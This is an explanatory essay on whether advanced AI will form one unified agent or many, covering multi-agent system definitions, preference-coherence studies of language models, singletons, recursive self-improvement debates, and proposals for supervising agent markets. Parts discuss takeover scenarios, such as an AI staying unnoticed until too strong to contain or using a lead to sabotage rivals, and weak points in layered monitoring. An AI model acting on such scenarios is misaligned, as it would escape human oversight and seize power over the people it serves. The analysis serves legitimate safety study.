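# One agent or many: how advanced AI may be organised, and how influence spreads among AI systems

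## What it means for an AI system to be one agent or many

In AI research, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses among possible actions and carries them out, in a way that people can usefully describe as pursuing goals. A simple example is a program that tries to book a flight, finds it full and books a later one. Much writing about advanced AI describes a single, very capable agent acting alone. But developers increasingly run AI agents in groups, and researchers disagree about whether to model a group as one agent or many. The choice has practical consequences. Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that groups of agents bring risks of their own that making each agent safe will not necessarily remove.

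Most of the agents in question run on language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces a whole answer. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed after training. The context changes from one use to the next. It consists of the text and data the model can draw on while producing its next output, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. Copies are cheap because, as Hammond and colleagues note, a developer can spread the cost of one training run over millions of instances.

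A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes the core of an agent when the surrounding software treats some of that text as actions (a search, a command, an edit to a file) and feeds the results back into the model's context. Several agents form a multi-agent system if each chooses its own actions and they affect one another through messages, shared memory or a shared environment.

Suppose a company wants to replace its old billing software. It starts one instance of a language model as an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator assigns parts of the job to a thousand other instances of the same model. Whether the company is using one agent or a thousand and one depends on whether the question is about how the system is built, how it behaves, what identifies it, or who holds power over what it does. People often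 confuse these four questions, but they have different answers for the billing project.

### How the system is built

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), which suits the question of how a system is constructed.

- A is the set of agents, a₁ to aₙ. In the billing project n is 1,001.
- E is the environment the agents share: here the company's code, its test machines and its customer database.
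- C is the communication structure, a list of which agents can send messages to which. In the billing project the orchestrator has a link to each worker and the workers have no links to one another.
- Ω is the orchestration policy. It settles how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether the orchestrator can override a worker, whether memory lasts from one round of work to the next, and when the work stops.

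Each agent in A also has four parts: a reasoning policy (usually a language model), a set of available actions, a memory, and a decision function π that maps the agent's history to its next action. The agent works in a loop, starting with a history h₀ that contains the task description. At each step t, it selects an action αₜ = π(hₜ), and the environment returns an observation oₜ. The software adds the pair (αₜ, oₜ) to the history to form hₜ₊₁, shortening the history if it exceeds the amount of text the model can take in.

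When n = 1, the system is single-agent. Kim and colleagues describe it as having a "solitary reasoning locus", meaning that all perception, planning and action run through one sequential loop under one language-model instance. Giving that instance tools, or having it criticise its own drafts, adds no agents, because the criticism happens inside the same loop. When n is greater than 1, the system is multi-agent, and C and Ω begin to matter. Kim and colleagues compare the performance of a single agent with that of four multi-agent arrangements. Independent agents send their results to a common collection point and never communicate with each other. Centralised agents communicate only with an orchestrator. Decentralised agents all communicate with one another, and hybrid systems combine an orchestrator with some direct links between workers. Connecting a thousand workers to an orchestrator takes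 a thousand links, while connecting a thousand agents to one another takes 499,500.

By this definition, the billing project is clearly many agents in the centralised arrangement. In practice, the difference is in what each agent can remember. A single loop can draw on its whole history, at least until the software trims it. Worker 12 has only its own history, and it learns what worker 700 has found only if the orchestrator passes it on in a short message.

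The definition has no separate term for goals, though, so a goal enters only as task text in h₀. This means n would be the same whether a thousand loops served the same goal or worked against each other.

### How it behaves

Whether a system acts as one agent depends on its choices. Economists and decision theorists standardly describe choices with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. For risky options, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds the products and takes the option with the highest total. If outcome x₁ has probability p₁, and so on, the total is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

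John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent's preferences fit such a function exactly when they satisfy four conditions, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also uses to evaluate language models. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). If it ranks one option between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to it as the middle option (continuity). Mixing the same third option into both A and B, in equal proportion, doesn't change how it ranks them (independence). A unified agent is then a system whose choices as a whole fit one set of beliefs and one ranking of outcomes that meets these conditions.

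A language model can choose consistently between outcomes without its preferences detectably affecting how well it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another, and fitted a utility ranking to each model's answers. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of choices held back from the fitting, which looks like strong evidence that each model has one utility function. Zhou and Ackerman then had the same models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a winning text would bring about an outcome from the top or bottom of the model's own ranking. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the text with the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able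 to do better work, since texts they wrote after simply being urged to perform well won 76.8% of comparisons.

Models' answers were less consistent in other tests. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each answered twelve sets of moral choices, one for each combination of six levels of severity and two orders of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted the answers in 36 of the 60 resulting sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with a single ranking fitting ten of its twelve sets.

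Models' judgments about money are also inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $500 for one flight and $420 for another, it should also estimate that the traveller would be indifferent between them when the first costs $80 more. The models' averaged answers to the two kinds of question disagreed persistently, and no single utility function reproduced both. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the results bear more on the coherence of their judgments than on any aims of their own.

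A single ranking seems to fit a current model well when the questions share one format, but much less well across formats. So even a lone chatbot, which is built as one agent, can fall short of being a unified agent.

The test is harder for the billing project because it covers the choices of all 1,001 instances together. Ford and colleagues averaged over repeated separate calls to a model, so in a sense they already tested a crowd of short-lived instances, but those instances had nearly identical contexts. The billing workers' contexts differ more. Worker 12 may have read a file that gives dates in the American order, while worker 700 has read one that uses the European order. Both want the same finished software, but each will "correct" the other's work. They rank outcomes the same way but have different beliefs, which is enough to stop the group from being a unified agent.

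Agents that share a goal and agree on the facts can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3.5 on driving rules, one on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. Both versions aimed to clear the road. When paired in simulation, they failed in 31 of 40 scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models are old and the researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the failure rate is a poor guide to other systems. Copies with the same weights would at least start with the same habits, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from one base model may find it easier to reason about each other.

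### What identifies it

A third way to count agents is to ask which of them are the same entity. Philosophers ask this to work out which entity, if any, has a language model's apparent beliefs and desires. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates and add two that involve personas. A persona is the character a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant that developers aim for in the later stages of training. The number of agents in the billing project varies greatly depending on which candidate we count.

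| What counts as one | Number in the billing project |
|---|---|
| The model: one set of weights | 1 |
| A physical instance: a piece of hardware running the model | Depends on the data centre; one chip can serve several workers, and one worker can move between servers |
| A virtual instance: the model as it runs in one conversation | 1,001 |
| A thread: one conversation, even if the provider switches models partway | 1,001 |
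| An instance-persona: a stretch of one virtual instance with a stable persona | 1,001, or more if any worker changes persona |
| A model-persona: every stretch, in any conversation, where the same model has the same persona | 1, if all the workers keep the assistant persona |

Without a qualifier, "instance" means a running copy with its own context, which corresponds to the virtual instance. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to virtual entities bound to conversation threads, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread because a model stores internal results as it processes each piece of text, and later steps in the same conversation can look them up. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at position 101 draws on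 64,000 links to results stored at earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. Switching to another model breaks these links even though the transcript carries over.

Beckmann and Butlin offer this in response to Birch, who is more sceptical. He thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for any lasting individual. Dense connections may not add up to a mind, but they do tie worker 12 more closely, in a concrete sense, to its own earlier steps than to worker 13, which normally receives only text from it.

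*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) starts with users who read an unfamiliar text and recognise the manner of Claude, Anthropic's model family. Loi argues that they may be recognising a real character, or persona, meaning a stable set of tendencies, without having identified any particular individual. Different individuals can have the same character, and an individual's character can change. Loi presents this as a hypothesis that experiments have yet to test. If Loi is right, an observer who finds that a thousand AI workers sound alike can infer very little about how many individuals there are.

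### Who holds power

The last question concerns the world outside the machine: how many parties make the decisions that count? Hammond and colleagues use the word principal for the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. The billing project has one principal, the company. Its managers can stop the workers, rewrite their instructions or throw the results away, and to a customer or a competitor the whole arrangement is one party. (If the orchestrator approves changes faster than any manager can read them, some of that power has in practice moved to the orchestrator.)

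If the developer instead rents the same thousand instances to a thousand rival firms, one each, there is still one set of weights and perhaps one persona, but there are a thousand principals with competing interests. Hammond and colleagues point out that the agents could still conflict even if each is faithful to its principal, because the principals want different things. Conversely, one government could run a thousand different models from a dozen developers, in which case there would be many sets of weights and many loops but one holder of power. The limiting case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which could run on any number of instances.

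There are three competing views of advanced AI on these questions. Defenders of the unified-agent view expect sufficiently advanced AI to act on one set of beliefs and one ranking of outcomes, and some expect one such agent to end up in control. Defenders of the many-agent view expect general capability to come from large numbers of interacting agents, none of which needs to be generally capable by itself. Some theorists hold that an agent can be made of subagents, smaller agents that keep their own goals, so the same system can be one agent at one level and many at the level below.

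## The case for one unified agent

People who hold the unified-agent view often expect each advanced AI to be a unified agent and one of them to end up in control. Neither prediction follows from the other, because many perfectly consistent AIs could keep one another in check, and a world government could consist of people who agree about very little.

### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world government wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

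A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten. Bostrom also counts a moral code, provided that it coordinates behaviour across the whole of society and its followers can enforce it. A machine singleton might stay almost invisible and enforce only a few background rules, so a future full of agents pursuing different goals could still be a singleton. All these forms can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve.

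Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. He also argues that technologies such as surveillance and lie detection would make central control easier, though he grants that cryptography could make it harder. The historical trend seems fairly weak evidence, since a process that merges tribes into states need not go on to merge the states. AI could produce a singleton sooner, because an agency with a decisive technological lead could use that lead to stop anyone else from catching up. Bostrom acknowledges the danger that people could not leave a bad singleton and no neighbour could overtake it, as can happen when a single state adopts ruinous policies.

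If no singleton forms, much depends on how many AIs share power. Four AIs of similar strength would each have to work out what the other three will do, and would probably form alliances, so game theory is the natural way to study them. Among many millions, no single AI's choice would matter much, so economics and evolutionary biology become better guides. An argument against a singleton may leave open whether four AIs or four billion would hold power instead.

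### Whether an early lead can become permanent

Much of the case for a single winner rests on recursive self-improvement. An AI that is good enough at AI research improves its own design, the improved version does the research better, and the gains compound. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's position, an AI would probably go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, because it can change its basic mental architecture and people can't change theirs. On this view, the AI would attract little notice until it was too strong to contain.

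The argument depends on capability doubling several times during the leading project's head start. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one of them a time τ ahead, and capability doubles every T. The leader is then 2^(τ/T) times as capable as the follower. With a lead of three months and a doubling time of four months, the ratio is about 1.7. With the same lead and a doubling time of one week, it is 2¹³, or 8,192.

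Whether the ratio then grows depends on the returns to self-improvement. We can model capability C as growing at the rate dC/dt = kCᵃ, where k sets the pace and a measures how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement.

- If a = 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. The leader never pulls further ahead in relative terms.
- If a is less than 1, growth continues but the ratio shrinks towards 1, so a head start matters less and less.
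- If a is greater than 1, the ratio grows without limit. The equation even has the leader reaching infinite capability at a finite date, which can't be literally true, but the leader might have won long before the equation breaks down.

A lead could also become permanent in the first two cases if the leader used it to sabotage its rivals, as Bostrom's shortcut supposes. The rivals would then have a reason to combine against it. If allies' power adds up, a leader 1.7 times as powerful as each rival could beat any one of them but would lose to two together, while a leader 8,192 times as powerful could beat a thousand combined. So the argument depends on a round of improvement being very short compared with the lead, and on the gains continuing as the easy improvements run out.

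Hanson doubted both. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that develops a set of tools that improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this plan in real life. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had seen further ahead than nearly anyone and was using its own tools to improve them, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. No single team can generate them all, and a team that cuts itself off from the community loses access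 to everyone else's insights.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial design choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. They are smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms buy inputs from each other. On his reading of history, the form of life that now covers the Earth eliminated all others, while farming and industry spread with much less inequality between competitors, mainly because information had become easier to copy.

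Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. The most important addition to him was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Engelbart's tools helped people work but didn't change their brains, while an AI that rewrites its own reasoning changes what it uses to make further improvements. Hanson answered that he saw no reason for AIs to have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools, and he found a doubling time of about an hour wildly out of proportion to every earlier growth rate.

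I read the Engelbart case as good evidence about tools and poor evidence about automated researchers, because people remained the slow step throughout.

Recent competition between AI developers fits Hanson's picture better. Several companies are building models near the frontier at once, and their leads seem to last months rather than years. Some developers also publish their models' weights, which leaks information about as completely as anything on his list.

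That record can't settle what happens once AI systems do most AI research, because it is evidence about τ, the length of a lead, in a period when people still set the pace of improvement, and the argument depends on how far T will fall. Public releases may also understate the real gaps, since a company that followed the UberTool plan would keep its best system for internal use. Physical limits count against the argument. Training a large model can take months, and new chips and power stations take longer, however fast the software runs. If each round of improvement needs a three-month training run, a project with a three-month lead is one round ahead. An AI that could improve without retraining, for instance by rewriting the software around the model, would partly avoid that limit.

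Yudkowsky hoped for a singleton even if minds improved too slowly for one of them to take over. In that case, he wanted uploads (human minds running on computers) to set up a central constitutional system under majority control. He expected that without something like this, agents would waste vast resources on defence and on racing to colonise space, and he saw no other way to prohibit slavery everywhere. Hanson agreed that the right sort of singleton might be desirable, but he worried more about how one would be created, because a project that announces a plan to take over the world gives everyone else a reason to fight it, and the fight could do serious harm even if the plan would never have worked.

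### Why agents tend to displace tools

An obvious way to avoid a powerful AI with goals of its own is to build tools that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, then a prominent defender of this idea, distinguished tools from agents by what each does after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool summarises the result for a person, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but has no goal that would be served by tricking a driver into taking it.

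Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push developers from tools to agents, partly because people slow systems down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, no improvement to the software can more than double the system's speed. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay. As software improves, people also stop adding much to the quality of decisions. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided who won.

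Branwen thinks agents will also be more intelligent than tools, and offers a short proof. An agent can always give advice instead of acting, so it can do everything a tool can do. Its best option is therefore never worse than the tool's best option. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. A larger set of options can also take longer to search, so in practice an agent may do worse than a tool for quite some time.

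His examples from machine learning are more persuasive. A system that chooses which data to learn from can need far less of it. Suppose it must find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example shows only whether a given number is above or below the cut-off. With random examples, finding the cut-off to within a thousandth takes roughly a thousand examples. A system that always chooses the middle of the remaining range halves that range each time and needs about ten. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games and reached professional strength. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that never appeared in the human games.

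*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, those resources include the AI itself. It may be far better at many tasks than anyone else available, so the best plan is likely to assign tasks to the AI. A person may still have to approve the plan, but by approving it they give the AI the job that Karnofsky's design reserved for people.

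The argument has held up well as a forecast about products. *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because customers want it. One objection is that a language model gets most of its ability from predicting a fixed body of text, and agency is only a thin layer on top. This may be true, but the layer has been easy to add. Branwen observes that even GPT-3, trained only on prediction, could imitate agents well, since much of the text it learned from records what people did. Eric Drexler has argued that narrow tools will still win economically, a position that belongs with the many-agent view.

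A larger gap in the argument is that agents could outperform tools without one agent outperforming many. The thousand workers in the billing project are already agents, so the case for a unified agent needs a further premise, that a system planning over the whole task does better than several systems that each plan over a part.

Traffic illustrates one advantage of a single agent. Branwen mentions that navigation apps can make congestion worse when each one optimises for its own driver, an instance of Braess's paradox. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it, and a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then adds a shortcut that links the two narrow stretches and takes no time to cross. Every driver gains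 by using it, whatever the others do, so all 4,000 end up on both narrow stretches and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A single planner that controlled every car could keep the average at 65 minutes or slightly less.

But the city could get back to 65 minutes by closing the shortcut, without controlling any cars. Good rules can sometimes achieve most of what a central planner would. The superset proof doesn't show how often they can do so for AI agents, which is an empirical question.

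### Whether conflict between parts disappears

Even a system built as one agent may contain parts that work towards conflicting outcomes. The last argument is that training and reflection will remove such conflicts, either because the parts merge into a compromise or because one of them prevails. Conflict wastes effort, since if one part moves a system towards some outcome on 60 steps out of 100 and another moves it away on the other 40, the system makes a net 20 steps of progress when it could have made 100 without the conflict.

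*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then pays $2 more to add morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for limiting the membership to evenings. It now pays $6 a week, and the user can't attend the classes it paid to add. If the assistant only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has weighed the two differently from one decision to the next. Grace describes three pressures to fix this. The assistant may notice the waste and revise its preferences, its makers may correct it, or it may lose out to a more consistent competitor.

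Many writers have gone further and argued that a sufficiently capable AI must have a utility function and will therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that having a utility function, by itself, implies almost nothing about behaviour. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it makes exactly the movements it does make, and 0 to every other history. A similar function can be defined for any possible behaviour, so knowing that a system maximises a utility function doesn't tell us whether it is a ruthless planner or a twitching robot. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this logic but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

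Grace tries to supply that connection by arguing that the pressure acts on what is going on inside a system, regardless of how an observer could interpret its behaviour. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look identical, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, a twitching robot with conflicting preferences about ordinary things will tend to change when it resolves them. It is unlikely to end up wanting that exact sequence of twitches, and will more probably become a less wasteful version of itself that is better at pursuing its goals.

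This seems right, though Grace claims only that the pressure exists, and she notes that it has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. Training may put stronger pressure on AI systems. When the score depends on results, reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, penalises a system that goes round in circles. That answers Shah's objection for systems trained in this way, but the conclusion then depends on an assumption about how developers train AI rather than on the mathematics of utility functions.

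Training also removes only the conflicts that hurt performance during training. In the tests described earlier, models ranked outcomes consistently within one format but much less consistently across formats, roughly as one would expect if nobody had graded them on agreement between the two. Parts can also stop contradicting each other and still remain separate. A system that handles chemistry and negotiation may work better with specialised components, because no central part can take in all the information each one holds. One possible result is a single planner that holds all the long-term goals and directs components that have none. Such a system would fit the unified-agent view well, but the argument so far gives little reason to expect it rather than a stable compromise among several parts with their own goals.

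More training would also leave the billing workers with different beliefs, since those come from what each one has read.

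## The case for many interacting agents

On the many-agent view, the billing project doesn't need a worker that understands the whole company, as long as enough workers each understand part of it. Defenders of this view have to explain how a collection of systems could improve as fast as a single self-improving agent, and why the collection wouldn't become such an agent.

### Services that improve one another

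*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) set out an early and detailed model called comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, and it typically delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation system, for example, takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. Knowing a great deal about psychology and chemistry might help it translate better, but would not give it a goal to pursue once the translation is done.

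No fixed set of services covers every task, so Drexler includes the service of developing new ones. A client describes a need, some systems propose designs, others build and test them, and others look for faults or monitor the product in use. In his view, general intelligence is the ability to produce new capabilities on demand, and the systems have this ability collectively.

A collection of separate AI systems can also speed up its own progress. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as devising training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips. Suppose one system finds a better training method. Developers use that method to train a better chip-designing system, and the new chips make the next search for training methods faster. Progress accelerates even though each system does only its own job and stays fixed between releases. In the growth equation dC/dt = kCᵃ, C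 could measure the capability of the whole collection instead of a single agent, and a could still be greater than 1. So even if AI progress became explosive, that alone wouldn't favour a unified agent.

Drexler also argues that a system must be good at AI development before it can turn itself into a superintelligence, and that its owners could already use it to develop services at that point. They would then have much of what they wanted from a self-improving agent before they had one. This argument assumes they have enough time to build the services, which they might not if the system went on to become superintelligent in less than a week, as Yudkowsky expected.

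Language models have undermined another part of the case. In 2019, Drexler expected general agents to be harder to build than collections of specialised services. Developers have since found that one general model can translate, summarise and write code, and that they can easily adapt it to narrower jobs. Drexler accepts that this weakens his argument significantly, though not decisively, and that people will probably build general agents. He still knows of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable collection of task-focused ones.

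The change also affects what keeps a service within its limits. The 2019 report could assume that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, because developers would have no reason to add that ability. A language model that translates can often plan routes too. Its limits now come mostly from its instructions and from what the surrounding software lets it do, and changing either is easier than adding a missing ability.

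### Goals, plans and actions in separate systems

A collection of systems may also contain no agents. To act as an agent, a system needs goals, knowledge of its situation, an ability to plan, and some means of acting, but different systems can supply these. When a driver follows a navigation app, the driver supplies the destination and the car, and the app supplies the plan. The executor of a will takes goals from someone who has died and supplies the knowledge, planning and action.

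The billing company could divide its project in the same way. Its managers would write down the goal, one model would propose a plan, and simple software would carry out the steps the managers approved. This is attractive because the planner wouldn't need goals of its own. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it, so at least sometimes, the ability to plan something doesn't require a motive to do it. Nobody knows whether developers can train a very good general planner without also giving it goals that distort its plans.

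The separation also has to be maintained. If the software carries out every plan automatically and feeds the results back to the planner, the whole system observes, chooses and acts, so it is an agent even though none of its parts is one. Decomposition gives developers an alternative to building a unitary agent, but they could undo it with a few lines of code, and they have a reason to, because the managers who approve each step are the slowest part of the system.

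### Whether competition turns services into agents

Branwen's argument that people slow systems down applies here, and Drexler replies by distinguishing tactics from strategy. In a market or on a battlefield, quick reactions can be worth so much that people hand tactical control to AI systems despite the risks. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually leave time for people to evaluate advice, so people have much less reason to hand them over.

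This is a reasonable account of most strategic decisions today, but the time available depends on what competitors do. A board can spend a month deciding where to build a factory if its rivals take about as long. If its rivals' systems decide in an hour and are right nearly as often, taking a month puts the board's company at a disadvantage.

Competition can also gradually remove the limits on a service. A client who is happy with an AI translation of a contract may next ask the system to negotiate the contract, and later to run the purchasing department. All three are services, but running a department has no natural end and requires the system to deal with whatever comes up. Drexler concedes that selection can produce powerful agents from simpler systems, as it did in our evolutionary past. He expects developers to see many small failures first and learn which designs to avoid. That seems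 plausible for failures that are visible and do little harm, but less so for a system that works well until someone gives it much more authority.

So competition probably turns many services into agents, but it doesn't follow that they become one agent. Two rival firms' purchasing systems can become more capable and independent while still bargaining against each other, and a client can use one system to propose a plan and another to find fault with it.

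### General capability from a patchwork

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) present a more recent version of the many-agent view in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it could first appear as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills, in which no agent is general by itself.

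For example, several agents could work together on a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together the agents can analyse a company's finances, which none of them could do alone.

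The example shows that a group can have an ability its members lack, but here they lack it because each was given only part of the equipment. A single instance of a good model with a search tool, a document parser and a way to run code could probably write the report by itself, and it would still be one agent because its tools aren't agents. Showing that general capability is likely to appear in a group first therefore requires a reason why people won't give all the equipment to one agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite cost and dispersed knowledge.

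The cost argument is that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough and use software to route each task to a suitable model. Suppose a frontier model costs C per task, and a small model costs c and succeeds on a share s of tasks. Trying the small model first and sending its failures to the frontier model costs c + (1 − s)C per task on average, which is less than C whenever s is greater than c/C. If the frontier model costs $1 and the small one 5 cents, trying the small model first saves money if it succeeds on more than 5% of tasks. If it succeeds on 90%, the average cost falls to 15 cents.

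This assumes that spotting a failure costs nothing. The saving also depends on the price gap between the two models. If the frontier model's price fell to 6 cents, the small one would have to succeed on more than 83% of tasks to save money. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to stay slightly cheaper even then, but a slight difference wouldn't pay for much checking or routing.

They say less about dispersed knowledge, though it may be the better argument. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local, such as which supplier is usually late or which machine is about to fail. Prices let people respond to such facts without anyone collecting them all. AI agents would often have similarly limited access to information. A hospital won't open its patient records to a competitor's agent, however skilled that agent is, and no instance can fit every firm's files into its context.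 This argument supports having many agents, but they could all be instances of one frontier model, each with a different client's files.

### What longer task horizons change

Tomašev and colleagues also argue from the limits of individual agents. They note that most models have a time horizon below three hours on software engineering tasks. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

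The best models have since moved well beyond three hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, but even the full reduction would leave that model above four hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The paper claimed the three-hour figure only for most models, and it may still be right for them, but when AGI first appears depends on the best models.

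This weakens the premise considerably. If a single agent can often finish two working days' worth of programming, fewer jobs need a group merely because they are long. The first generally capable system is also more likely to be one model, although the ability to complete long software tasks doesn't guarantee ability elsewhere, and a 50% success rate is too low for much practical work.

A short horizon was always a fairly weak reason to expect groups to do better than a single agent. Suppose agents with a three-hour horizon divide a 24-hour job into eight three-hour pieces. If each piece has an independent 50% chance of success, all eight succeed in one of every 256 attempts at the whole job, on average. If someone can reliably check each piece and have it redone after a failure, the job takes an average of 16 attempts at individual pieces. But one agent could work through the same pieces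 with the same checks. The group would finish sooner if the pieces could be done in parallel, but most of the improvement comes from the checking.

Longer horizons weaken the economic arguments less. Cheap models remain useful as long as the price gap is large, and developers can build software around an agent that makes it better at one kind of work but worse at others. The argument from dispersed knowledge is hardly affected, because an agent with a longer horizon still can't read records that their owner keeps private. These arguments support a future with many agents that have different owners and information, but each agent might be generally capable. That would fit the many-agent view but contradict the patchwork hypothesis, in which no single agent is general.

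### Detecting and supervising a patchwork

If general capability arose in a group of agents, people might not notice at first. A developer can test a new model before releasing it, but a network of agents from different companies has no release date. Tomašev and colleagues think such a network could become general gradually, as members add skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at assigning tasks. It might not need an orchestrator if agents could find and buy one another's skills directly. Common standards make this easier. The Model Context Protocol gives agents a uniform way to connect to tools and data, and Agent2Agent gives them a uniform way to communicate with each other.

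Testing every combination of agents in advance would be impossible, because a thousand agents can form about 41 billion groups of four. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking instead for groups that routinely solve tasks across a wide range of subjects that none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters in the record of which agents communicate with each other.

Customers would presumably notice if a group of agents did impressive work for them, but each customer would see only its own job, so nobody might recognise the full range of what the group can do. This worry is strongest when each agent has narrow abilities. If the most capable agent already has nearly general abilities, its developer's ordinary tests should give some warning.

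The proposed safeguard is to have agents trade inside a supervised market. Suppose a company wants its agent to sell bookkeeping there. The agent would first have to pass safety tests, for example showing that it resists malicious instructions and that people can reliably stop it. The company would register the agent under a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner and declare its role as a data analyst. The market would then let the agent query certain tables but not run code. Before accepting a risky job, the agent would deposit money, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

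The agent would work in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where operators control and monitor connections to the outside. A person would approve any payment made outside the sandbox. The market would record each transaction in a log that nobody could alter unnoticed, and an AI judge might check the finished accounts before the client paid. If activity suddenly spiked, automatic circuit breakers could raise transaction costs or pause part of the market. Agents would also pay for harm they impose on others. An agent that filled a shared database with material that was 95% duplicate would pay a high fee, because the duplicates make every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. Outside the market, courts would assign liability and insurers would charge more for riskier agents.

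These measures form four layers: market rules, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Tomašev and colleagues argue that governing visible transactions may be easier than aligning the hidden reasoning of one powerful system. They acknowledge that one layer can make up for another's failures only if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons. If each layer independently misses 10% of dangerous actions, one in 10,000 gets past all four, but if every layer misses the same actions, one in ten does. Since a few developers supply most of the leading models, the agents, the judges and the monitors could easily share weaknesses.

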